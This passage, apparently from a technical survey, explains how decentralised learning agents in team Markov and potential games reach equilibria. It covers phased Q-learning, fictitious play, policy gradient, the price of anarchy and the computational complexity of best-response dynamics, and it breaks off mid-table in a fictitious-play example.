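So far the agents have known how good each action would be. If they have to learn this by trial and error, they also face non-stationarity, which inertia alone doesn't solve. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) deal with this in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* by dividing time into long phases. All agents may change their baseline policies only at the end of a phase. Each agent sees the state and its own actions and rewards, but not the other agents' actions, and it need not know that other agents exist. In each phase an agent does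 the following.

1. It follows its baseline policy, but with a small probability $\rho$ it takes a random action instead, so that it gets to try everything.
2. After taking action $a_i$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates its estimate of that action's value with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i')\big].$$

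3. At the end of the phase, it checks whether its baseline action is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best estimate in every state. If so, it keeps the policy.
4. If not, it still keeps the policy with probability $\lambda$ (the inertia). Otherwise it switches to a random choice among the policies that pass the test in step 3.

Q-learning's convergence guarantee holds again because the partners' behaviour doesn't change within a phase. The tolerance prevents noise from making an agent switch between two equally good actions.

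Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for weakly acyclic games. In such a game, the agents can get from any deterministic joint policy to a deterministic equilibrium through some sequence of strict best responses, one agent at a time. Other sequences may cycle. Every team Markov game is weakly acyclic, since each strict best response raises the shared reward. For any $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance, if the phases are long enough, the probability that the agents are at an equilibrium eventually stays above $1-\varepsilon$. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the agents settle at one equilibrium with probability 1.

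The theorem requires $\rho$ and $\delta$ to be below thresholds that depend on the whole game. In particular, $\delta$ must be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference between the values of two actions. An agent that doesn't know the game can't compute that difference, so in practice someone has to guess how small $\delta$ should be.

In the simulation, the agents were at an equilibrium far more often when phases were longer. Arslan and Yüksel used a two-agent prisoner's dilemma, which is not a team game. The state recorded, with some noise, whether both agents had just cooperated. They ran 1,000 updates from each of the 16 possible starting points. The agents were at an equilibrium 26% of the time with phases of 10 steps, 93% with 100 steps, and 99% with 1,000.

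### The clock that the agents share

The agents exchange no messages, but the method still assumes coordination, mainly that all agents start and end each phase together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel, 2023) extends the method to continuous states by sorting them into bins. Each agent may use its own bins, but all agents must share update times fixed in advance and see the full state.

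Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, remove the need for a shared clock by making agents forget old experience faster. With the usual decreasing learning rates, old experience keeps much of its weight. Suppose a partner changes its policy after 900 of the 1,000 times that an agent has tried some action. A plain average still gives 90% of the weight to the old policy. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the old policy's share is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. Inertia also helps, because it creates long stretches in which no agent changes its policy, giving the estimates time to catch up. But estimates with a constant rate never stop fluctuating, so Yongacoglu and colleagues guarantee equilibrium with high probability, rather than the permanent settling that Arslan and Yüksel get from lengthening phases.

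### Replying to the average of the past

In fictitious play, agents can all update in every round, but each responds to how often its partners have chosen each action so far. After $n$ rounds, one more action moves these frequencies only $1/(n+1)$ of the way toward that action, so what each agent responds to changes less and less. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), a survey, credits Monderer and Shapley with proving in 1996 that fictitious play converges in every common-payoff game.

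The record converges, but the agents' actual play can stay uncoordinated. In the matching game, this happens if the agents start mismatched and keep their current action whenever the partner's record is evenly split.

| Round | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Share of action 1 in agent 1's record | Share of action 1 in agent 2's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
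| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both records approach an even split. This is an equilibrium because if both agents chose by independent coin tosses, neither could gain by changing, and the team would earn 5 on average. But these agents always choose different actions, so they earn 0 in every round. If they broke ties at random, they would match at the second even split on average and stay matched from then on.

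Fictitious play is harder to define for a Markov game, because the value of an action depends on what everyone will do in later states. Baudin and Laraki (2021), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, have the agents keep two things for each state $s$: a record of the actions played there and an estimate $u(s)$ of what the state is worth. In each state the agents then play a one-shot game with the payoff

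$$f_{s,u}(a) = (1-\gamma)\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s').$$

In this game, each agent chooses its best reply to the record, and $u(s)$ moves a little towards the payoff that the records imply. When all agents share one reward, the records converge with probability 1 to the set of Nash equilibria in which each agent's action depends only on the current state.

The proof assumes that the agents observe each other's actions, that they know the rewards and transition probabilities, and that play can get from any state to any other whatever the agents do. It gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can be very slow. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, note that the proof also assumes the agents all use the same estimate $u$, which takes some implicit coordination. If each agent updated its own estimate from its own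 best replies, the estimates could drift apart, and the one-shot games would no longer have a common payoff. Sayin and colleagues prove convergence with separate estimates, but only for common-payoff Markov games in which a single agent controls the transitions. Baudin and Laraki allow the agents to start from different estimates, as long as they all use the same update formula.

### Moving together in small steps

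Agents can all update in every round if each changes only a little. In policy gradient methods, for example, an agent shifts its action probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its reward fastest.

In the matching game, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play action 1. The expected reward is $J = 10\,[pq + (1-p)(1-q)]$. If the agents change $p$ and $q$ by $\Delta p$ and $\Delta q$ at the same time, the reward changes by

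$$10(2q-1)\,\Delta p + 10(2p-1)\,\Delta q + 20\,\Delta p\,\Delta q.$$

The first two terms are what each agent expects to gain if the other doesn't change. The last term is the effect of both changing at once, which neither agent takes into account. Starting from $p=1$ and $q=0$, a full swap has $\Delta p = -1$ and $\Delta q = 1$, so an interaction of −20 cancels the expected gains of 10 each. If each moves by only 0.1, the expected gains are 1 each and the interaction is −0.2, so the team gains 1.8. Making both moves ten times smaller makes the expected gains ten times smaller and the interaction a hundred times smaller.

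Suppose each agent changes its probability by $\eta$ times its slope, so that $\Delta p = 10\eta(2q-1)$ and $\Delta q = 10\eta(2p-1)$, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. If the agents start at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, simultaneous best responses make them swap actions forever, but steps with $\eta = 0.01$ lead both to play action 1 with certainty after 13 steps. If they start exactly mismatched, at 1 and 0, small steps take them to the coin-toss equilibrium, which earns 5. With $\eta = 0.1$ or more, they swap forever from that start, as they do with best responses.

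Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove that small steps work in every Markov potential game, which includes all team Markov games. In such a game, the slope of an agent's reward with respect to its own policy equals the slope of the potential. When all agents step at once, the result is therefore a single step uphill on the potential, as if one planner had taken it. Such a step can't lower the potential if it is short compared with how sharply the potential curves. A safe step size is

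$$\eta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2n\gamma A_{\max}},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has. With two agents, two actions each and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is about 0.00014.

If the agents know their slopes exactly, they reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium within a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If they estimate the slopes from sampled play, the bound grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64. The constants are also large. For the two agents above, with ten states, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound with exact slopes is at least 58 billion steps. This is a worst-case bound, and typical behaviour can be much faster, as in the matching game, which took 13 steps.

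Agents that learn in phases can change their policies completely, but need long periods in which nobody changes. Small gradient steps require neither phases nor inertia, but all the agents must use a suitably small step size. That is also a form of coordination, because the safe size depends on $n$ and $A_{\max}$, which an agent unaware of its partners can't know. The phased method settles only at deterministic equilibria, so agents using it in the matching game would always end up earning 10, whereas agents taking gradient steps can end at the coin toss.

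Large moves can be much faster when they converge. In the three-player random games of Ashkenazi-Golan and her colleagues, simultaneous best responses converged roughly a thousand times faster than a policy gradient method, though the policy gradient method reached slightly higher payoffs. The players knew their payoffs exactly, so the comparison leaves out the time needed to learn a best response, which takes most of the time in the phased method. Experiments with neural networks compare the two approaches under more realistic conditions.

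Neither approach guarantees the team optimum. Leonardos and colleagues prove convergence to an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) notes the same limitation in Arslan and Yüksel's phased algorithms. In the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10, two agents that both start on $a$ stay there under either approach.

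## How good is the coordination it reaches?

In the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10, the agents settle for 2 only if the first one to move faces a partner who already leans towards the inferior action. In the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, they can end up at an inferior equilibrium even if nobody leans towards anything. Agents A and B have three actions each, and the team earns:

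| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team optimum is a0 with b0, worth 11. But a1 with b1, worth 7, is also an equilibrium, because the team would earn −30 or 6 if A alone switched, and −30 or 0 if B alone switched.

Suppose both agents start by choosing among their three actions at random. Against a random A, B's actions earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, so B's best response is b2. Against a random B, A's actions earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so A's best response is a2.

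| Turn | B moves first | Reward | A moves first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both random | −3.44 | Both random | −3.44 |
| 1 | B picks b2 | 1.67 | A picks a2 | 3.67 |
| 2 | A picks a2 | 5 | B picks b1 | 6 |
| 3 | B picks b1 | 6 | A picks a1 | 7 |
| 4 | A picks a1 | 7 | No change | 7 |

Each turn raises the team's reward until it reaches 7, where it stops rising regardless of which agent moved first. Claus and Boutilier's simulated agents, which learned by trial and error and explored less over time, followed the path shown in the left half of the table.

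The agents reach the optimal payoff of 11 only if the first mover's partner already plays its part most of the time. If B splits its remaining probability equally between b1 and b2, A's best response is a0 only when B plays b0 more than 65% of the time. The corresponding threshold for A is 61%.

### The pull of the safe action

The −30 entries are the main cause of poor coordination. Action a0 is the best choice if B plays b0 but a terrible one if B plays b1, whereas a2 never earns less than 0. An agent that judges its actions by their average payoff against many possible partners will therefore prefer a2. Researchers call this pull towards actions that are safe against many partners relative overgeneralisation.

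Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, describe the same problem by comparing what happens when one agent deviates. They say a joint action "shadows" an equilibrium if the worst payoff from a lone deviation is lower at the equilibrium than at that joint action. In the climbing game, a2 with b2 shadows both equilibria, because a lone deviation from either equilibrium can earn −30, while a lone deviation from a2 with b2 earns at least 0. The agents are drawn to a2 with b2 first, but it is not an equilibrium, and the improving moves from there lead only to the equilibrium with payoff 7.

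In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the team earns 10 if both agents choose their first action or both choose their third, 2 if both choose their second, a penalty $k$ if one chooses the first and the other the third, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, the first and third actions each earn $(10+k)/3$ on average and the second earns 2/3. So if $k$ is below −8, the second action is the best response and the team settles for 2. In their simulations, the agents reached one of the good equilibria less often as the penalty grew.

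Penalties aren't the only reason a team can fall short. If we replace each −30 in the climbing game with 0, B's actions earn 3.67, 4.33 and 1.67 on average against a random partner. If B moves first, it picks b1, A replies with a1, and the team still gets 7.

Under iterated best response, this averaging matters only on the first turn, because after that the agents reply to fixed actions. Independent learners face it for much longer because their partners keep exploring. Matignon and colleagues found that plain Q-learning reached the optimum in 16% of 500 runs of the climbing game, even with the exploration schedule tuned for the best results. It reached an optimum in 97% of runs of the penalty game with $k = -100$, but changing a single setting of the schedule could turn success into failure.

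Learning the whole reward table doesn't solve the problem either. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners do this, so they have an accurate estimate of the 11, but they can still settle at the inferior equilibrium because each chooses the best reply to what its partner usually does.

### The chance of reaching the optimum

Altabaa and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that learning ends at each equilibrium. It applies to phased learning like Arslan and Yüksel's, if the phases are long enough for agents to find their true best responses. An agent that could gain by switching picks a new policy according to fixed probabilities. The next joint policy then depends only on the current one, and the process can't leave an equilibrium once it reaches one.

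Let $Q$ hold the probabilities of moving between joint policies that are not equilibria, and let $R$ hold the probabilities of moving from those to each equilibrium. The probabilities of ending at each equilibrium are the entries of

$$(I - Q)^{-1}R = (I + Q + Q^2 + \dots)R.$$

Each term in the sum covers the runs that wander among non-equilibria for a given number of steps before they settle.

For the climbing game, suppose each agent that could gain by switching does so with a fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1. There are nine possible starting pairs of actions:

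- One is the optimum, and the team stays there.
- In four others, exactly one agent starts on its part of the optimum. The formula gives each of these a 50% chance of ending at 11.
- The remaining four always end at 7.

If all nine starting points are equally likely, the chance of reaching the optimum is $(1 + 4 \times 0.5)/9 = 1/3$. Taking turns also gives 1/3, because the team reaches the optimum of 11 exactly when the first mover's partner starts on its part of it.

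In other games the chance of reaching the best outcome is much smaller. Suppose ten agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 10 if all of them choose 1, and otherwise it earns a tenth of the number of agents that choose 0. Each agent tosses a coin for its starting action, and then they take turns choosing a best response. The first mover's best response is 1 only if the other nine all started with 1, which has probability 1/512. Otherwise it chooses 0, every later agent does better with 0 too, and the team ends up earning 1. With twenty agents, and each 0 worth a twentieth instead of a tenth, the chance is about 1 in 524,000.

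The size of the reward for the optimum does not affect how often the team reaches it. If all agents choosing 1 earned a million instead of 10, in 511 of 512 cases the team would still end with a payoff of 1. Altabaa and colleagues note that the chance of reaching the optimum can be arbitrarily low, and that in the worst case the agents reach it only if they start there. They credit Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel with the result that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the team optimum. Agents that respond only to their partners' current policies keep no record of better outcomes, so they cannot tell a good equilibrium from a bad one.

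### Stalling below a single peak

So far, each game has had several equilibria that no small joint change could improve. Turn-taking can also stall when the reward has only one peak. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, give an example, which we multiply by ten and shift so that the best reward is 0. Two agents each choose a number between −100 and 100, and the team earns

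$$J(x_1, x_2) = -10\,|x_1 + x_2| - x_1^2 - x_2^2.$$

The agents do best when their numbers are small and cancel out, so the optimum is (0, 0). $J$ is concave, meaning that its value halfway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. It therefore has no lower peaks where the agents could get stuck.

Let agent 1 start at 4. Agent 2's best response is −4, and the team earns −32. If agent 2 moved a little towards 0, the penalty on its squared action would fall by about 8 per unit, but the mismatch penalty would rise by 10 per unit. The same is true of agent 1, so neither agent moves and the process stops at (4, −4). The team would earn −18 if both agents moved to (3, −3), but −35 if only one of them moved.

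The agents reach the optimum only if agent 1 starts at exactly 0. If it starts anywhere else between −5 and 5, agent 2 cancels its number exactly and the process stops. If it starts above 5 or below −5, the agents end at (5, −5) or (−5, 5), which earn −50.

Anand and Karmarkar describe alternating best responses as coordinate ascent, which raises the reward by adjusting one agent at a time, and say that it ends at a local maximum. In their finite setting, a local maximum can only mean a point that no agent can improve alone. In the example here, (4, −4) is not a local maximum in the usual sense, because the nearby point (3.9, −3.9) earns more.

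The kink in $|x_1 + x_2|$ causes this. Where a function is differentiable, its slope in a diagonal direction is the sum of the slopes in each agent's own direction. If neither agent can gain by a small change alone, then no small joint change helps either, and for a concave function that means the agents are at the maximum. This sum rule fails at (4, −4), where the team loses 2 per unit if either agent moves towards 0 alone but gains 16 per unit if they move together.

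Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that if the shared part of the reward is differentiable, every equilibrium maximises the potential and iterated best response converges to that maximum. They assume that the agents' rewards are concave and that the shared part includes a small term that makes it strictly concave. A term that depends on only one agent's action can have kinks without affecting the result. Radner's theorem for teams likewise requires the cost to be both convex and smooth.

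With $5(x_1+x_2)^2$ in place of $10|x_1+x_2|$, each agent's best response is −5/6 times its partner's number. Starting from 4, the agents reply with −3.33, then 2.78, and after 27 replies they are within 0.05 of the optimum.

For rewards with kinks, Krishnan K.S. and colleagues propose minorisation-maximisation, which at each step moves to the joint action that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the squared distance from the current joint action. In the example with $\beta = 1$, it goes from (4, −4) to (2, −2) to (1, −1), halving the distance to the optimum each time. They prove that the method approaches the best equilibrium exponentially fast, whether or not the reward has kinks.

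It works because both agents' actions change in the same step, which requires solving for them together. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues also try a version in which three simulated robots take turns maximising the penalised reward, but the proof doesn't cover it. At an equilibrium, an agent moving alone already does best by staying put, and a penalty for moving gives it more reason to stay. The turn-taking version would therefore stop at (4, −4) too.

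Small simultaneous steps do better here. In the simulations of the two-agent example, agents that each followed their own slope reached the line where the numbers cancel, then moved along it to (0, 0). Agents that used best responses reached the line faster but stopped there.

### How bad can the worst equilibrium be?

Since the agents might end up at any equilibrium, it helps to have a guarantee for the worst one. The price of anarchy is the reward of the worst equilibrium divided by the reward of the team optimum:

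$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\min_{\pi \text{ a Nash equilibrium}} J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi} J(\pi)}.$$

The price of anarchy here is the team's reward in the worst equilibrium divided by the best reward it could achieve. Higher is therefore better, and 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. The ratio is informative only if the rewards aren't negative.

In the climbing game, the worse deterministic equilibrium earns 7 out of a possible 11, a ratio of 0.64. In another equilibrium, each agent plays its first action with probability 5/16 and its third with probability 11/16. This earns 55/16, about 3.44, which lowers the price of anarchy to 5/16, or 0.31.

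Roughgarden developed a general way to bound the price of anarchy in one-shot games, using a condition that he called smoothness. It has nothing to do with differentiability. In a team, a game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for any joint action $a$ and any alternative $a^*$,

$$\sum_i \big[J(a_i^*, a_{-i}) - J(a)\big] \;\ge\; \lambda J(a^*) - (1+\mu) J(a),$$

with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu \ge 0$. The left side adds up what the team would gain if each agent, one at a time, switched to its part of $a^*$ while the others stayed put. The condition requires these separate switches to capture enough of the value of $a^*$.

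The bound follows in two lines. Let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ the team optimum. No agent can gain by switching alone, so every term on the left is at most 0. Therefore $0 \ge \lambda J(a^*) - (1+\mu)J(a)$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{J(a)}{J(a^*)} \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}.$$

The same argument works for randomised equilibria if we take averages. The climbing game doesn't satisfy the condition for any $\lambda$ and $\mu$. When the agents' joint action pays 7, either agent switching alone to its part of the optimum lowers the team's payoff by 37.

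### Teams that cover ground

Iterated best response works much better for teams that spread out to cover an area. Suppose each robot chooses a position that covers some sites, and the team earns the total value of the sites that at least one robot covers. Starting from any arrangement $a$, suppose each robot in turn tries its position in the best arrangement $a^*$, then returns to its original position before the next robot moves.

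1. A robot's switch can lose only the sites that it alone was covering. No site has two sole coverers, so these losses add up to at most $J(a)$ over all the robots.
2. The switches gain every site that $a^*$ covers and $a$ doesn't, and these are worth at least $J(a^*) - J(a)$ in total.
3. So the separate switches add up to at least $J(a^*) - 2J(a)$.

This is the smoothness condition with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, so every equilibrium earns at least half the optimum.

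A team can come close to that limit. Suppose robot 1 can reach site A, worth 100, or site B, worth 99, and robot 2 can reach A or site C, worth 1. If robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is at C, the team earns 101, and neither robot can raise the total by moving alone. The best assignment, with robot 1 at B and robot 2 at A, earns 199.

In *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend the bound to problems that last many steps. They assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that each agent chooses its action from its own state alone, like robots that move independently but share a reward. If the smoothness condition holds for the reward at every step, the bound $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ holds for the whole problem. When one agent switches to its part of the optimal policy, the others' movements don't change, so the one-step inequalities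 can be added up over time. Moving robots that cover sites therefore also earn at least half the optimum at any equilibrium. If the agents' possible gains from changing policy alone add up to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee falls by $\varepsilon/(1+\mu)$, which is $\varepsilon/2$ for these robots.

A game can have a poor equilibrium overall even if the equilibria at each step are good. Zhang and colleagues give a two-agent example in which the worst equilibrium at each step, taken on its own, earns at least half the optimum for that step. Each agent's first choice fixes its states for the rest of the game. The team's total payoff is 2 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. If each agent plays A with probability 3/4, neither can gain by changing alone, and the team earns 1.75, or 7/16 of the optimum, which is just below half.

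Changing how the agents are rewarded can improve the worst case. Zhang and colleagues analyse the covering problem with a shared reward and with two alternatives. The first gives each agent its marginal contribution, the value the team would lose without it. This differs from the shared reward only by an amount the agent can't affect, so the equilibria and the bound of 1/2 are the same. The second divides each site's value among the agents that cover it.

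How the value is divided matters. Suppose each of $k$ agents at a site receives a fraction $f(k)$ of its value, with

$$f(1) = 1, \qquad f(k+1) = k f(k) - \frac{1}{e-1}.$$

This gives $f(2) \approx 0.42$ and $f(3) \approx 0.25$. The smoothness condition then holds with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/(e-1)$, where the agents' payments are on the left and the team's reward is on the right. We can check this one site at a time, taking each site to be worth 1. A site that only $a^*$ covers adds at least 1 to the left side. A site that both arrangements cover adds at least $f(k+1) - kf(k) = -1/(e-1)$, where $k$ is the number of agents there now. A site that only the current arrangement covers adds at least −1. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. The game still has a potential, so agents that take turns reach an equilibrium.

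In the example with sites worth 100, 99 and 1, this rule gets the robots out of the bad equilibrium. Robot 2 receives 1 at site C but would receive 42 by joining robot 1 at A, so it moves. Robot 1 then also receives only 42, so it moves to B for 99, and the team earns 199. Robot 2's move temporarily lowers the team's reward from 101 to 100, which a best response can't do when the reward is shared.

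The sharing rule can also lower the team's reward. Suppose two robots can each reach a site worth 100 and another worth 40. With a shared reward, they always end up covering both sites, which earns 140. Under the sharing rule, a robot alone at the smaller site gets 40 but would get 42 by moving to the larger one, so both end up there and the team earns 100. The rule raises the worst-case bound, but a team may earn less in easier cases.

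### Guarantees for learning agents

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games*, apply these ideas to policy gradient methods. They let only one agent update at a time to avoid non-stationarity, and show that convergence results for single-agent reinforcement learning then extend to Markov potential games. They also use smoothness and the price of anarchy to bound how far the resulting policies can be from the best cooperation, which gives the first such guarantees for variants of policy gradient under best-response dynamics. In their experiments, updating one agent at a time significantly improved cooperation for several policy gradient methods, in both classic and more complex games.

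*Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, an earlier preprint by three of the same researchers (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022), shows how such a guarantee can work. Each agent takes $K$ steps of natural policy gradient while the others' policies stay fixed. Each step multiplies the probability of every action by an amount that grows exponentially with the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the agent's current behaviour. Only the agent with the largest gain then keeps its new policy. The process reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium if $K$ is at least $4/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$.

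Their smoothness condition applies to the agents' total discounted rewards. For a joint policy $\pi$ and an alternative $\pi^*$, it requires

$$\sum_i V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) \ge \alpha V(\pi^*) - \beta V(\pi),$$

where $V$ is the sum of the agents' values $V_i$, and every equilibrium then earns at least $\alpha/(1+\beta)$ of the optimum. The condition allows agents to affect each other's states, which Zhang and colleagues' does not. But Zhang and colleagues object that conditions of this kind are hard to verify, because someone has to compute the values of whole policies, whereas their own only involves the reward at each step.

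The preprint also bounds how long the team can perform badly before it reaches an equilibrium. The covering problem shows why such a bound exists. Suppose five robots share a reward, and the robot with the largest possible gain always moves next. While the team earns less than 45% of the optimum ($J < J^*/2.2$), the gains from the robots' separate switches add up to at least $J^* - 2J > 0.2J$. The largest of the five gains is therefore more than $0.04J$, so the reward grows by more than 4% per turn. A team that starts at 10% of the optimum needs at most 39 turns to reach 45%, and it stays above that level because its reward never falls.

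Simultaneous updates did best in the preprint's experiments, unlike in those of 2026. Two, three or five agents each controlled a local state of 0 or 1 with 90% reliability and shared a reward for being in the same state. When all the agents updated at once with natural policy gradient, they learned fastest and came closest to the optimum. Updating one agent at a time came second, and ordinary policy gradient came last. More exact best responses didn't always help. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires 4,000 steps per agent, but when Chen, Zhang and Doan tried values of $K$ from 1 to 50, 5 was best for teams of three and five.

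The theory doesn't show whether updating in turn or simultaneously leads to better coordination. A price of anarchy bound applies to every equilibrium, however the agents reached it, so it gives the same guarantee for simultaneous updates if they converge. Which schedule tends to find better equilibria depends on the game and the starting policies, and the two sets of experiments favor different schedules.

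## How long can it take?

The time a team needs is the number of turns multiplied by the time each turn takes. In a one-shot game with a reward table, a turn is quick because the agent only compares the rewards of its own actions. In a Markov game, the agent has to solve a single-agent problem each turn, which may take thousands of episodes if it learns by trial and error. The number of turns is harder to predict than the time each one takes.

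Even when each turn is quick to compute, the whole process may take a long time. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes a form of best-response turn-taking that finds equilibria robust to small mistakes by the agents. Each turn takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game's description, but the proof shows only that the number of turns is finite.

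### Two agents and one table

Suppose agent 1 chooses a row and agent 2 a column, and each has $K$ actions. Once agent 2 has replied to a row, the team earns the highest reward in that row. Every later change raises the reward, so agent 1 can't return to that row, because no entry in it is high enough. The same holds for columns. Each agent therefore switches to each of its actions at most once, and the process ends within about $2K$ changes. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, give the exact limit as $2K-1$, which is 19 changes when each agent has ten actions.

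The same argument holds in a team Markov game, except that each row is a whole policy. With three actions and ten states, each agent has 59,049 policies, so the limit is about 118,000 changes. With 100 states, it is about $10^{48}$. Each turn is still tractable if the agents see the state, because standard methods solve the single-agent problem in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

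A team that accepts an approximate equilibrium can avoid this problem. For example, the limit on passes in Song and colleagues' algorithm doesn't depend on the number of policies.

### More agents

With $N$ agents, each turn is a reply to one combination of the partners' actions. There are $|A|^{N-1}$ such combinations for each agent. If an agent faces a combination that it has already replied to, the team can earn no more than it did after that reply. Since every change raises the reward, nobody can have changed anything in between, and the process is over. With a fixed order of turns, the process therefore takes at most

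$$N\,|A|^{N-1}$$

turns, which is the worst case that Durand and Gaujal (2016) report in *Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games*. Five agents with ten actions each could need 50,000 turns, and ten agents could need 10 billion.

At that limit, turn-taking needs more look-ups than brute force, which reads the whole reward table once and also finds the team optimum. Each of the 50,000 turns compares ten rewards, for a total of 500,000 look-ups, and the table has only 100,000 entries.

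### Large teams with short descriptions

The reward table of a large team is too big to write out. For 100 agents with two actions each, it would have about $10^{30}$ entries. But the reward often has a short description. Suppose 100 radios each choose one of two channels, and each linked pair has a weight that the team earns when the two radios are on different channels. At most 4,950 weights describe the whole game.

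A radio's turn is quick because it only adds up the weights of its links to each channel and picks the channel with the smaller total. If the weights are whole numbers, every change raises the team's payoff by at least 1, so there can't be more changes than the total weight. With weights of at most 10, that is 49,500 changes. But a weight with 50 binary digits can be as large as $10^{15}$, which makes this limit useless. Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018), in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, note that local search on such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

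There is strong evidence that even a cleverer method would not find an equilibrium quickly. The radio problem, which computer scientists call local max-cut, belongs to the class PLS, for polynomial local search. In a PLS problem, the task is to find a candidate solution with no better neighbour. It is easy to compute how good a candidate is, and easy to find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. Local max-cut is also PLS-complete, which means that every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for local max-cut would therefore solve every PLS problem in polynomial time, and nobody has found one.

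Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a deterministic equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. In a congestion game, each agent picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. The agents have separate costs, but every congestion game has a potential. Giving every agent this potential as its reward makes them a team with the same improving moves and deterministic equilibria, so the hardness result applies to teams too. The proof also implies that some sequences of improving moves are exponentially long. Predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than finding one.

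A weaker goal isn't always easier to reach. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) considers joint actions in which no agent plays its strictly worst response. Finding one in a potential game is also PLS-complete, however many actions each agent has. Allowing agents to randomise doesn't seem to help either. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) cites a proof that finding any equilibrium of a congestion game, randomised or not, is CLS-complete, and researchers believe that CLS, like PLS, has no general polynomial-time algorithm.

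### Structures that converge fast

Congestion games settle quickly, whatever their delays are, when each agent picks a single resource. With $n$ agents and $m$ resources, there are at most $nm$ different delays, one for each resource and number of users. Replacing every delay by its rank, from 1 to $nm$, doesn't change which moves are improvements. The potential is then a sum of $n$ ranks, so it is at most $n^2m$, and every improving move lowers it by at least 1. Ten agents choosing among five resources therefore make at most 500 improving moves, although they have almost 10 million joint actions.

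Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking extended this result in 2006 to matroid congestion games. In these games an agent may choose several resources, but it can always reach its best set by swapping one resource at a time, improving its outcome with each swap. This holds when an agent chooses any three of ten machines, but generally not when it chooses a route through a road network, because a driver who replaces one road usually has to replace others too. The three researchers also proved that no weaker condition on the agents' available sets guarantees fast convergence.

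A team may also earn a good reward long before it settles. Let $W$ be the total weight of all links between the radios, and $J$ the weight the team currently earns. If each radio in turn tried the other channel and then switched back, the gains would add up to $2W - 4J$, because every link has two ends. With 100 radios, the best single switch therefore closes at least 4% of the gap between $J$ and $W/2$. If the radio with the largest gain always moves next, then after 113 turns the team earns at least 49.5% of the optimum, however large the weights are. *Assignment Games with Conflicts* (Anshelevich, Postl and Wexler, 2018) gives general conditions under which potential games reach good outcomes quickly, though those outcomes may not be stable.

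### Why replying to the past is slow

Fictitious play, in which agents reply to the whole record of past play, can be extremely slow even with two agents and a small table. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, prove this with a common-payoff game whose rewards form a spiral. With four actions each, the table is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
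|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
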